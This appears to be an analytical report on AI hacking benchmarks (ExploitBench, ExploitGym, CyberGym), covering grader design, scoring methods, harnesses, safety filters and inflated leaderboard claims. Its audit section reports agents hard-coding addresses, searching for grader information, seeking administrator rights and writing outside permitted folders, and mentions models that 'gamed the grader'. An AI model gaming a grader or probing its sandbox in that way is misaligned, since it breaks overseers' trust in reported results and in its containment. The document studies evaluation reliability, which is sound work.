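ExploitBench replaces the single flag with 16 steps, and a program checks each one. Cybench had already given credit for partial progress by splitting its puzzles into subtasks, each with a question for the agent to answer, such as which file contains a certain flaw. The example in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* shows that such questions also give hints, because they tell the agent what kind of flaw to look for. ExploitBench requires the agent to demonstrate an ability instead of answering questions about the bug.

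| Tier | Steps | What the agent must show | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | 2 | That its input runs the patched function and the patched lines | A tool records which lines ran |
| Triggering the bug | 3 | That its input makes the vulnerable build misbehave | Crash comparison and sanitizers |
| Primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | Finding an object's address, forging an object, reading memory, writing memory | Random challenges |
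| Primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | Leaking three kinds of address, reading anywhere, writing anywhere | Random challenges |
| Taking control | 2 | Redirecting the program, then running its own code | A secret address, then a secret name |

To test whether an agent can read memory, the grader writes a random number to memory and gives the agent's function the address. The function has to return the number. Since the grader picks a new number each time, the function can't reliably return it without reading the memory. In the test for writing, the function writes the number and the grader reads it.

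To test whether the agent can redirect the program, the grader reserves a block of memory at a random address and makes it non-executable. If the program jumps to the block, the processor raises an error, and the grader checks that the error occurred at exactly that address. To test for code execution, the grader generates a short random string, and the agent's code must rename the program's main thread to match it. JavaScript has no function for renaming a thread, and V8 never renames the main thread, so Lee and Brumley argue that only an attacker running their own instructions could do it.

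The grader's designers had to close several loopholes. In an early prototype, a submission could fake a crash by exiting with code 139, which Linux reports after a memory error. A submission could also have read the grader's secrets from a file. The results travel through a separate channel from the program's ordinary output because a submission could otherwise have printed the expected answer there.

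The strict test for code execution rejects an exploit that runs code on a different thread, or that finishes by launching an existing program, as ExploitGym's agents do with catflag. Either could be a serious attack in practice.

The next table shows results from May 2026 for some of the models in the main setup. It gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage, counting the best of three runs per bug.

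| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside sandbox | Primitive outside sandbox | Redirected the program | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

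None of the eight public models ran code in this setup. (GPT-5.5 did so on one bug with OpenAI's own harness.) GPT-5.5 gained a primitive outside the sandbox on two bugs but redirected the program on only one of them, the one the paper's abstract mentions.

The middle columns also show differences between the public models. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM 5.1 but never built a primitive, while GLM 5.1 built primitives on three bugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on more bugs than GPT-5.5 but never escaped it. These differences are small enough that a few bugs could reverse them, but they fit Lee and Brumley's view that each stage takes different skills.

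The first column, by contrast, is almost useless for comparing models, because the agent has the patch, and many patches include a test that already reaches the faulty lines or even triggers the bug. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests but left them in, and advise readers to focus on the higher tiers.

Readers can also confuse one tier with another. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, announced that GPT-5.5 "bypassed the V8 sandbox ~50% of the time". The paper's results don't support this, because GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on at most two of the 41 bugs in any setup. It built primitives inside the sandbox on about half the bugs (20 with OpenAI's harness and 22 with coaching), and Bugcrowd may have mistaken these for sandbox escapes.

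By September, the strongest model, Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The benchmark's 16 steps can therefore no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

### Three rounds and unlimited submissions

An agent in ExploitBench can submit a file for grading as often as it likes within its 300 turns. For each submission, the grader runs the exploit in three rounds and changes the memory layout and the secrets every time. The agent gets credit for a step only if it succeeds in all three rounds. (One sentence in the paper also describes the rounds as "combined by union", which would normally mean that a single success was enough. But the same sentence requires success in every round, and so do two other passages.)

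Lee and Brumley expect this rule to favour reliable exploits, and accept that it will sometimes deny credit to ones that work only intermittently. If an exploit works 80% of the time and the rounds are independent, it passes all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so a single submission fails almost half the time.

An agent keeps any step it has achieved, even if later submissions fail. It can submit the same file again and get three new rounds. The chance of at least one pass is 76% after two submissions and 97% after five. Resubmitting helps less when the exploit is less reliable.

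| How often the exploit works | Passes one submission | Passes at least once in 5 | Passes at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 51% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 13% | 49% | 93% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 15% |

A credited step thus doesn't prove that the exploit behind it is reliable, since an exploit that fails half the time can earn full credit if the agent keeps resubmitting it. The rule still makes it harder for exploits that rarely work to earn credit, and it is much stricter than ExploitGym's flag, which requires only one success in any number of tries. Agents may not resubmit unchanged files very often, since they usually respond to a failure by revising the exploit. Running each finished exploit another 20 times and publishing the success rate would be an easy way to show how reliable it is.

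Some exploits written by models are probably very reliable. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a bug whose publicly known exploits worked only by chance. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. A grader that gives this exploit the same credit as one that fails half the time does not measure a difference that matters to attackers.

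### What the audit found

The three rounds are much better at stopping another kind of false success. An agent can run its exploit once, note the address it finds, and paste that address into the final version. The exploit then works only while the memory layout stays the same. Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs and found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses. None earned credit, because the layout changed between rounds and resubmitting the file could not help.

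The 429 cases were not necessarily all attempts to cheat, since the paper's example, the address 0x12345678, looks more like a placeholder or a test value than one copied from memory. In another 19 cases, agents searched for information about the grader or tried to gain administrator rights, and in two they tried to write files outside the permitted folder. The test environment blocked all of these attempts.

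A description of the published data, copied on the site AlphaNeural, mentions runs "where the model gamed the grader". This wording suggests that some attempts to game the grader succeeded, though it may refer only to failed attempts, which would fit the paper's account.

The audit's figures also seem to leave out the most important model, Mythos Preview. Nine models with three runs on each of 41 bugs would make 1,107 runs, but the audit covers 615. That is exactly the total for five models, and five of the nine come from developers other than Anthropic, so the published counts probably exclude the Claude models. Mythos Preview still had to pass the same three rounds on each of its 18 bugs, so hard-coded addresses can't explain its result. But the audit's counts provide no extra evidence that it didn't use some other trick.

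The published accounts also disagree about who ran the Claude models. Lee and Brumley write that they ran all the experiments themselves and that Anthropic provided only credits for using its models. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. An automatic grader makes this less worrying, because anyone with the exploit and the test environment can rerun the check.

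### Judges or automatic checks

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to work without a model as judge. They argue that a judge brings in its own biases and may confuse an ability an agent claims with one it has demonstrated. Their other concern is training, because developers increasingly use benchmarks to reward models, and a judge that gives different verdicts on the same exploit makes the reward noisy. An automatic check gives the same result whenever it runs the same submission with the same random values.

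Wang and colleagues use a judge because a captured flag doesn't show whether the agent exploited the assigned flaw. Checking that means following an attack through unfamiliar code, often over several steps. They could not easily write an automatic check for this across 161 ordinary software projects, as well as V8 and the Linux kernel. ExploitBench's checks required about a thousand lines of code inside V8 alone, and its test for code execution relies on a peculiarity of V8's main thread. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that a different engine would need a new test, and that ExploitGym's flag is better for measuring how many bugs lead to code execution of any kind.

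The worry about claimed abilities doesn't apply very well to ExploitGym. The agent must capture the flag first, so the judge never decides whether an exploit worked. At worst, a lenient judge can credit a real break-in to the wrong bug. The worry about training is more serious. An error rate of a few percent matters little over a few hundred runs, but a model in training makes far more attempts and can learn which kinds of exploit the judge wrongly accepts.

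Automatic checks, like flags, can fail to show which bug a submission exploited. Lee and Brumley's grader tests primitives and code execution on the vulnerable build, and a different flaw in that build can produce the same results. They describe the grader as aligned with the intended bug "by design", but the case of Astra running code through a bug it remembered suggests otherwise. The grader will always give the same submission the same credit, even if that submission exploits the wrong bug.

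Testing each finished exploit on the patched build as well would catch some of these cases, because an exploit that still works there can't depend on the flaw that the patch removed. But an exploit for an unrelated flaw might also fail there, since exploits often rely on the exact position of code in one build, and even a small patch can move that code. A person or a model would still have to read the failed exploits to find out which flaw each one used.

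## From single runs to a headline score

Testers combine the grader's verdicts on individual runs into one number, and their method can change the result a lot. In their main runs, Lee and Brumley counted a V8 bug as a success if at least one of three runs achieved code execution. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of the 41 bugs, or 44%. On those 18 bugs the median was two successful runs out of three, so one run per bug would have succeeded on roughly 12 bugs, or 29%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives the model's average as 9.55 of the 16 steps, or 60%.

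The average is higher because it includes partial progress. It may also include steps that the agent never demonstrated, because a run that achieves code execution automatically scores 16, according to the documentation of *exploitbench eval*, software for running the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots the average share of steps. By that measure, Mythos Preview scored about twice as high as GPT-5.5, which averaged 4.30 steps with OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs, while GPT-5.5 did so on one.

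### Limits on time, turns and money

Agents could keep working almost indefinitely, so testers have to limit each run. ExploitGym's main limit is two hours, and ExploitBench's is 300 turns. Lee and Brumley give CyberGym's limit as about 100 steps and $2 per task.

Wang and colleagues also ran two models on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved roughly 15 tasks, nearly all within half an hour. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, with no sign of levelling off. A half-hour limit would therefore have made the gap between the two look smaller. Together, all seven models solved 190 tasks in their two-hour runs, and adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Some of the 49 extra tasks may have been solved more because of the second attempt than because of the extra time.

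How much a model can do within a time limit also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on a faster service than its public one, then converted the times to the public speed, according to a footnote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Some of the converted times exceed the two-hour and six-hour limits.

Lee and Brumley limited turns to avoid this problem. To show how large it is, they note that the number of turns in ExploitGym's two-hour runs varied about eightfold between models. Most of that spread came from differences in how long the models ran. Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls, 54 per task, mainly because it stopped after 14 minutes on average. Calls per minute, a better measure of speed, varied only 2.6-fold, from 2.1 for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, though that is still enough to affect a ranking.

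Turn limits can also bias comparisons between models. Lee and Brumley found that text per turn varied roughly threefold between models, so some did much more thinking in 300 turns than others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work that tends to reason at greater length. Sol did better on ExploitBench with 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600.

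In May, Lee and Brumley doubted that the 300-turn limit explained why the public models stalled, because the failed runs did not cluster at the limit. The limit clearly can matter for newer models. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's set of 20 recent V8 bugs, but called the figure an artifact of the limit because Sol scored 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits". GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

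A spending limit would favour cheap models. The average ExploitBench run cost less than $1 with the cheapest models and $204 with Mythos Preview. Cost is also a poor measure of effort. Lee and Brumley halved their costs, without changing the scores, by sending requests directly to the providers instead of through an intermediary.

Cost is still worth reporting because it matters to attackers. Mythos Preview's 123 main runs cost about $25,000, or $1,400 per bug on which it achieved code execution. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these bugs.

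Testers can report how successes accumulate over time instead of relying on one cutoff. Anthropic reported that, in a test that started from crash inputs, Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight different ones in roughly 12 hours.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a 20% chance per attempt has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, 67% in five and 83% in eight.

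This formula works for one task but not for a whole benchmark's average. Suppose one agent always solves the same 30 of 100 tasks, and another has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 30% on a single attempt. If a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the first agent still scores 30%, while the second scores about 66%.

Real agents fall in between. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Sol must have had little or no chance on many of the tasks it failed, and more attempts would not have helped much.

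The success rate on a single attempt better measures what someone can expect from one run, while the best result of several attempts is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying in private. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits as near 0%, since the model had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. But if there were 300 attempts, for example, the success rate was about 0.7%, and a hundred more would have a roughly even chance of producing at least one more exploit.

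Published scores use different numbers of attempts. ExploitGym's main results allow one attempt and ExploitBench's allow three, but Gooding points out that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score combines five attempts per bug. Cheng and colleagues report the best of eight attempts on their own benchmark, which measures how much money a model could steal from flawed financial programs on blockchains.

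Cheng and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 ExploitBench bugs. This figure pools the main runs with a second set in which the harness coached the model, so it is effectively the best of six. The Decoder attributes the 21 to the coached runs alone, but the paper reports 16 for those. If Mythos Preview reached only 21 bugs even with six attempts, Astra's two extra attempts can't explain its 100% score.

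Testers can also choose the best of several settings. OpenAI's September scores are the highest at any reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks. This makes sense for estimating the most a model can do, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives the same reason for testing capabilities at maximum effort. But choosing the highest score also favours lucky results. If five settings are equally good and chance typically moves each score by one point, the highest will on average be about 1.2 points too high. Choosing the best of many training checkpoints inflates the score in the same way.

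### Harnesses and coaching

Lee and Brumley tested how much the harness matters by running ExploitBench in three ways. Their main setup gives every model the same simple harness, which doesn't help the model manage a long history. The coached setup adds automatic messages that prompt an agent to submit what it has if it goes 50 turns without grading anything, to consolidate its progress when it has used 75% of its turns, and to continue if it stops early. The third setup, which they ran only with GPT-5.5, uses Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness.

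| Model and setup | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside sandbox | Primitive outside sandbox | Ran code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, main | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 41 | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 41 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 29 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
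| Mythos Preview, main | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 41 | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

With coaching, GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13. Switching from the main setup to Codex CLI raised the count to 20 at about a fifth of the cost, partly because Codex CLI often ended runs early. Two quite different changes had a similar effect, so the main setup probably understated what GPT-5.5 could do. With either change, GPT-5.5 still fell far short of Mythos Preview.

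Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8 with coaching. Lee and Brumley attribute the drop to the coaching, but they also report about three times as many failed connections to Google's service, which ended runs early. Gemini also reached the vulnerable code on 11 fewer bugs, though almost every model does this easily when given the patch. The failed connections probably explain much of the drop.

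Running every model in the same harness makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, but a model may work better with tools its developer built for it. Someone assessing danger would want to test each model with the best harness an attacker could get. Wang and colleagues ran each model in ExploitGym with a recommended harness, so their ranking compares combinations of models and harnesses.

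They also gave Mythos Preview extra instructions in a separate file, while the other models received the standard prompt. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues' account is more specific and probably right. The extra file may explain some of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 (157 tasks to 120), but nobody can say how much without a run that omits the file.

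### Refusals and filters

A developer can stop a model from writing an exploit by training it to refuse, or by adding a separate filter that checks requests and responses and blocks some of them. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through special access programmes that switch off the filters but leave the trained refusals in place.

They then switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, and the number of tasks it solved fell from 120 to zero because the filters blocked every exploit attempt. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools. In the others, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests and was still exploring when the filters stopped it.

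Trained refusals had a much smaller effect. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. GPT-5.4 solved about 6% of the tasks it attempted, so at that rate it would have solved only two or three of those it refused.

Giving up early may have lowered Opus 4.7's ExploitGym score more. It solved 7 tasks and spent an average of $3.40 per task, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15 and spent an average of $21.76. On ExploitBench, where the prompt tells agents that they must not give up, Opus 4.7 built primitives inside the sandbox on 12 bugs, only one fewer than GPT-5.5. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, but a lack of persistence may partly explain Opus 4.7's low ExploitGym score.

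A model's willingness to comply also depends on the request. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed a set of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and Sol 1.5%. Sol completed only 2.0% even through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders access without the filters. Yet with the same access, Sol had the better ExploitBench result at 300 turns. Its refusals in one test are evidently a poor guide to whether it will refuse in another.

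A score may reflect a model, a product or a policy on who gets access. OpenAI measured Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym without production safeguards, but the version it launched refuses to write exploits. The same table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, but according to a footnote, that score comes from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Scores measured without safeguards are useful for judging what a trusted user, or someone who gets around the safeguards, could do, but not what an ordinary customer can do.

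### Sampling error

A benchmark includes only some of the tasks its designers could have chosen. If the 41 bugs in ExploitBench were a random sample of similar bugs, Mythos Preview's 18 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 59% for its best-of-three success rate on such bugs. Even 41 successes out of 41 would give a lower limit of about 91%. The bugs are not a random sample, so the uncertainty about V8 bugs in general is larger, and no such interval applies to software other than V8.

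ExploitGym's 898 tasks give a narrower interval. Mythos Preview's 157 successes correspond to 17.5%, with an interval of 15.1% to 20.1%, and GPT-5.5's 120 successes to 13.4%, with an interval of 11.3% to 15.7%. These overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference could easily be luck, because both models attempted the same tasks. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. (The extra instructions could still be part of the reason.)

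Variation between runs is a separate source of error, and it matters even to readers interested only in these tasks. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs without coaching and 16 with it. Cheng and colleagues counted 21 bugs when they pooled the results, so the model succeeded on 13 bugs in both setups and on the other eight in only one. The difference between 18 and 16 is therefore no evidence that coaching made the model worse.

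### What a leaderboard row needs to state

To compare two scores, a reader needs to know the exact model and harness, the prompt, the reasoning effort, the limit on each run, and how many attempts the testers made and how they combined them. The reader also needs to know whether the filters and the target's defences were on, how many tasks there were, and what counted as success. The next table covers some of these details for five prominent scores.

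| Score | Limit | Attempts | Harness and prompt | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, May: 18 of 41 | 300 turns | Best of three | Same for all models | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, May: 157 of 898 | Two hours | One | Claude Code with extra instructions | Off |
| GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, June: 25.95% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra on ExploitGym, September: 42.4% | No time limit | Not stated | Not stated | Off |
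| Astra on ExploitBench, September: 100% | Not stated | Five per bug, combined | Not stated | Off |

The two papers are much more informative than the company announcements, but they also leave gaps. Lee and Brumley write that they used the general services for the public models, so the filters would normally have been on. Yet GPT-5.5 triggered most of the ExploitBench bugs, while on ExploitGym the default filters stopped it from making any progress. Either the filters reacted differently to the ExploitBench prompt or Lee and Brumley had special access.

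The June score for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), is nearly twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues reported in May. It corresponds to 233 of the 898 tasks, more than the 210 flags GPT-5.5 captured in May, so counting every flag as a success would probably not fully explain the increase. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts, or used a better harness. How fast the models seem to have improved also depends on which GPT-5.5 score is the baseline. Astra's 42.4% is more than three times the May score but only about 1.6 times the June score.

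The same announcement gives GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5% on ExploitGym. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on a new version of the test, which OpenAI had built itself. But OpenAI's later figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber is 32.1%. If that figure comes from the new version, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% there, more than seven points lower than in June. *exploitbench eval* recommends keeping the configuration file with the results, and publishing that file with each score would let readers see what had changed.

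## How public leaderboards become targets

When Berkeley researchers released CyberGym in June 2025, the best agents could reproduce only about a fifth of its 1,507 bugs. By August 2026 the top reported score was 97%, and security companies were issuing press releases about taking first place on its leaderboard.

### From 20% to 97%

In the CyberGym paper, Wang and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, the best result without "thinking" (extended reasoning before the model acts). With thinking, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0%.

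Scores then rose with newer models, but also with more attempts and better harnesses. *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), a talk by one of CyberGym's creators, gave 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 "with increased trials". Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, from February 2026, lists a model from the Claude Sonnet 4 series at 28.9%. If that is Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt per task, repeated attempts more than doubled its score. The same list gives GPT-5 39.4% in one harness and 60.2% in another, despite a lower reasoning setting in the second.

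The official leaderboard counts a task as solved if any one trial succeeds. Wang and colleagues put the number of trials in a separate column, so anyone who quotes only the score leaves that number out.

| Date | Entry | Score | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | One model, thinking off |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | One model, repeated trials |
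| February 2026 | SageAgent | 60.2% | A harness with GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | One model |
| May 2026 | Microsoft's MDASH | 88.45% | Over 100 agents using several models |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | One model |
| August 2026 | Sangfor AI | 93.2% | A security company's system |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | 97% | Seven models and a fuzzer |

The top score for a single model rose only slightly after April, from 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 83.8% for its later Claude Mythos 5. Scores above 85% came from companies that built systems around models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, in which some agents look for flaws, others argue about whether the flaws are real, and others write inputs to prove them. MDASH used only generally available models, yet it beat Mythos Preview, which the public could not use.

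TrendAI (2026), a unit of the security company Trend Micro, announced its 97% score on CyberGym on 26 August. Its system, AESIR, mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, which was already an old model by then. According to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, about 30% of the successful inputs needed no AI. AESIR first runs a fuzzer, starting from stored inputs that worked on related bugs, and uses a model only when the fuzzer fails. CyberGym has an average of eight bugs per software project, so an input that triggers one bug in a video library may be a good starting point for triggering another, but an agent that starts every task afresh can't reuse it.

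The 97% also looks like a running total. TrendAI spent about $6,000 on models over 60 rounds of development. Roughly 1,000 of the solved tasks needed a model, and TrendAI puts the cost of solving each one at about $6. The budget would cover only about one successful run per task, so AESIR can't have attempted the whole benchmark afresh in every round. It probably kept its successes and retried its failures, although TrendAI gives no results by round. This is a reasonable way to find out how many bugs a system can eventually reproduce, but the result isn't comparable with a score from one attempt per task.

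TrendAI concludes that a better model adds a few percentage points to a score and a better system adds 50. MDASH's result suggests that the system matters a lot, but TrendAI published no test that changed either the model or the system while holding the other fixed. TrendAI also claims that every top competitor combines several models, but CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) reports that Fudan University's Whitzard runs on a single model. Whitzard is third in TrendAI's own table with 91.2%, and an earlier version scored 68.9%.

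### One system, six scores

In July 2026, CyberGym began requiring agents to pick one final input for each task. Previously, an agent could submit several inputs and needed only one to reproduce the assigned bug. The new rule is closer to what a maintainer needs, since someone who receives 20 crashing files still has to work out which one shows the reported flaw.

Microsoft's results show how much the rule matters. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) announced a new security model and gave three scores for the same system.

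| Measure | What counts as a success | MDASH's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the vulnerable program through any bug | 96% |
| Any-of | At least one submitted input reproduces the assigned bug | 90.4% |
| Final submission | The one input the agent chose reproduces the assigned bug | 86.3% |

The gap between the first two scores is about 84 tasks, on which MDASH crashed the program but didn't reproduce the right bug. On about 62 more, it submitted a correct input but failed to choose it. (Microsoft also filtered out some doubtful crashes, so these counts are approximate.)

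Microsoft led its announcement with MDASH's score of 96%. The chart shows MDASH at 95.95% and four rivals between 83.2% and 85.6%, and the text says that MDASH beats "Mythos, Gemini and GPT". If the rivals' scores are for reproducing the assigned bug, as on the leaderboard, the chart compares two different measures. MDASH's lead over the best rival would then be ten points if MDASH is scored on any crash, but less than one if it is scored on its final submission. To Microsoft's credit, it explained the measures in a note at the bottom of the page, dated the day of the launch.

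Other figures for MDASH also circulated. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* repeats a June news report that put it at 96.55%, probably also an any-crash score. TrendAI's table of the August leaderboard lists it at 91.0%, which matches none of Microsoft's three figures. Including those three and the 88.45% from May, MDASH had six scores in about three months, although Microsoft changed the models inside it during that time.

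The changed rule also makes it hard to say who led in late 2026. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS claims first place with 95.02%, two points below TrendAI's score. NSFOCUS probably made its claim later, because TrendAI named Sangfor, with 93.2%, as the previous leader. NSFOCUS describes the rule of one final input, but TrendAI does not specify which rule it used, so the two companies may have led under different rules.

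### How scores travel

Developers of general models report CyberGym scores in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Wang and colleagues list such cards for Claude and for two Chinese model families, Kimi and GLM. Security vendors advertise their scores, and Chinese state television reported Whitzard's second place.

The description of a score can change as people repeat it. TrendAI's 97% is the share of known bugs for which AESIR produced a suitable crash input, and CyberGym requires neither an exploit nor a repair. Yet a TrendAI sales page, which offers comparisons with rivals such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft, calls the figure a "97% Exploit-Remediation Score". In *TrendAI tops CyberGym with 97% exploit-remediation rate*, Tarre (2026) wrote in a trade publication that CyberGym evaluates how well tools "identify and remediate vulnerabilities".

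TrendAI's English press release calls CyberGym an independent benchmark and quotes an executive on "CyberGym's validation". The Japanese version of TrendAI's post adds a note that would also have helped English-speaking customers. It explains that entrants run the test themselves and submit their results, that Berkeley did not run AESIR, and that the 97% score does not measure how often AESIR finds unknown flaws or protects real systems.

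Leaderboards that collect scores from elsewhere add little verification. In June 2026 LLM Stats ranked seven models on CyberGym, with Mythos Preview first, GPT-5.5 second at 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 third at 78.8%. It classed all seven results as self-reported and none as verified. When the same score appears on several websites, they may therefore all be repeating one company's claim.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Developers would find it harder to train for a classified test and couldn't easily advertise the result. But outside researchers couldn't check it for the kinds of grading errors they have found in public benchmarks.

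### A selling point and a warning

A high score on a hacking test can help sell a security product, but it can also be a reason to restrict a model. In the ExploitGym paper, Wang and colleagues caution that higher scores mean stronger exploitation abilities or risks, "not necessarily better or safer models overall". But LLM Stats lists CyberGym under "safety", and its CyberGym page directs readers to a ranking of the "best AI for safety".

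Some developers advertise their models' cyber ability but restrict who can use them. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* promises "world-class security" from a model available only to verified defenders. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating and released it only to approved defenders, but published its ExploitGym score.

Developers have reason to test a model differently for advertising than for safety assessment. For advertising, a company would want the best harness, many attempts and a generous definition of success. If its model was close to a danger threshold, it might prefer a short run in a plain harness, since a low score would avoid restrictions. OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning effort, which goes against the incentive to score low, at least for the scores it publishes.

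A security vendor that uses other companies' models has little reason to want a low score, because danger thresholds usually apply to models and their developers. If a government restricted anything that scored 90% on CyberGym, the rule would cover AESIR, which mainly uses Opus 4.6, but not Mythos 5 on its own. Yet Opus 4.6 exploited only 15 of ExploitGym's bugs, against 157 for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5's predecessor. The rule would therefore restrict AESIR because it is better at finding crashes, and could miss the more dangerous model.

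### Near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so high or so close together that it no longer separates the systems at the top. Constantin quotes a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in ...". Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that Cybench was already saturated, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Scores on CyberGym rose from 17.9% to 83.1% in about ten months.

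Public benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so CyberGym's saturation does not show that all of them are no longer useful. In May 2026 the best model still failed more than four-fifths of ExploitGym's tasks. Some claims of saturation therefore go too far. For example, David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells attack testing by AI agents, told Axios that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless".

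The case against CyberGym itself is stronger. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by depthfirst, another security company, argues that the benchmark's practical ceiling is below 100% because some failures have little to do with skill. For example, a task's description may not match its patch, or the grader may compare crashes incorrectly. The post concludes that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. depthfirst has some interest in replacing CyberGym because it has its own internal tests and plans to publish more about them, but evidence from others supports its claim that some tasks are flawed.

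When Microsoft examined MDASH's failures in May, it found that in 82% of the cases where the system had searched the wrong part of the code, the task's description was vague and named no function or file. In other cases, MDASH wrote an input in one fuzzer's format when the task expected another's. The CyberGym paper reports a manual check of 300 tasks, which found that the filter for poor descriptions had a precision of 96%. If the other 4% are flawed and the same holds across the benchmark, about 60 tasks have a description that is too thin or covers more than one fix. AESIR failed only about 45 tasks, so it must then have solved some of these. That is possible because a fuzzer can hit the right bug without a good description, but such a success is weak evidence of how well an agent reads code.

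Small differences in rank mean very little at this level. In TrendAI's August table, Whitzard, MDASH, Wiz Atlas and DARKNAVY's DoGNAVY hold third to sixth place with scores from 91.2% to 90.8%, a spread of about six tasks. If a system always solved most of the benchmark but had an even chance on each of 100 tasks, its total would typically vary by about five tasks between runs. With that much variation, the four could easily finish in a different order on a rerun.

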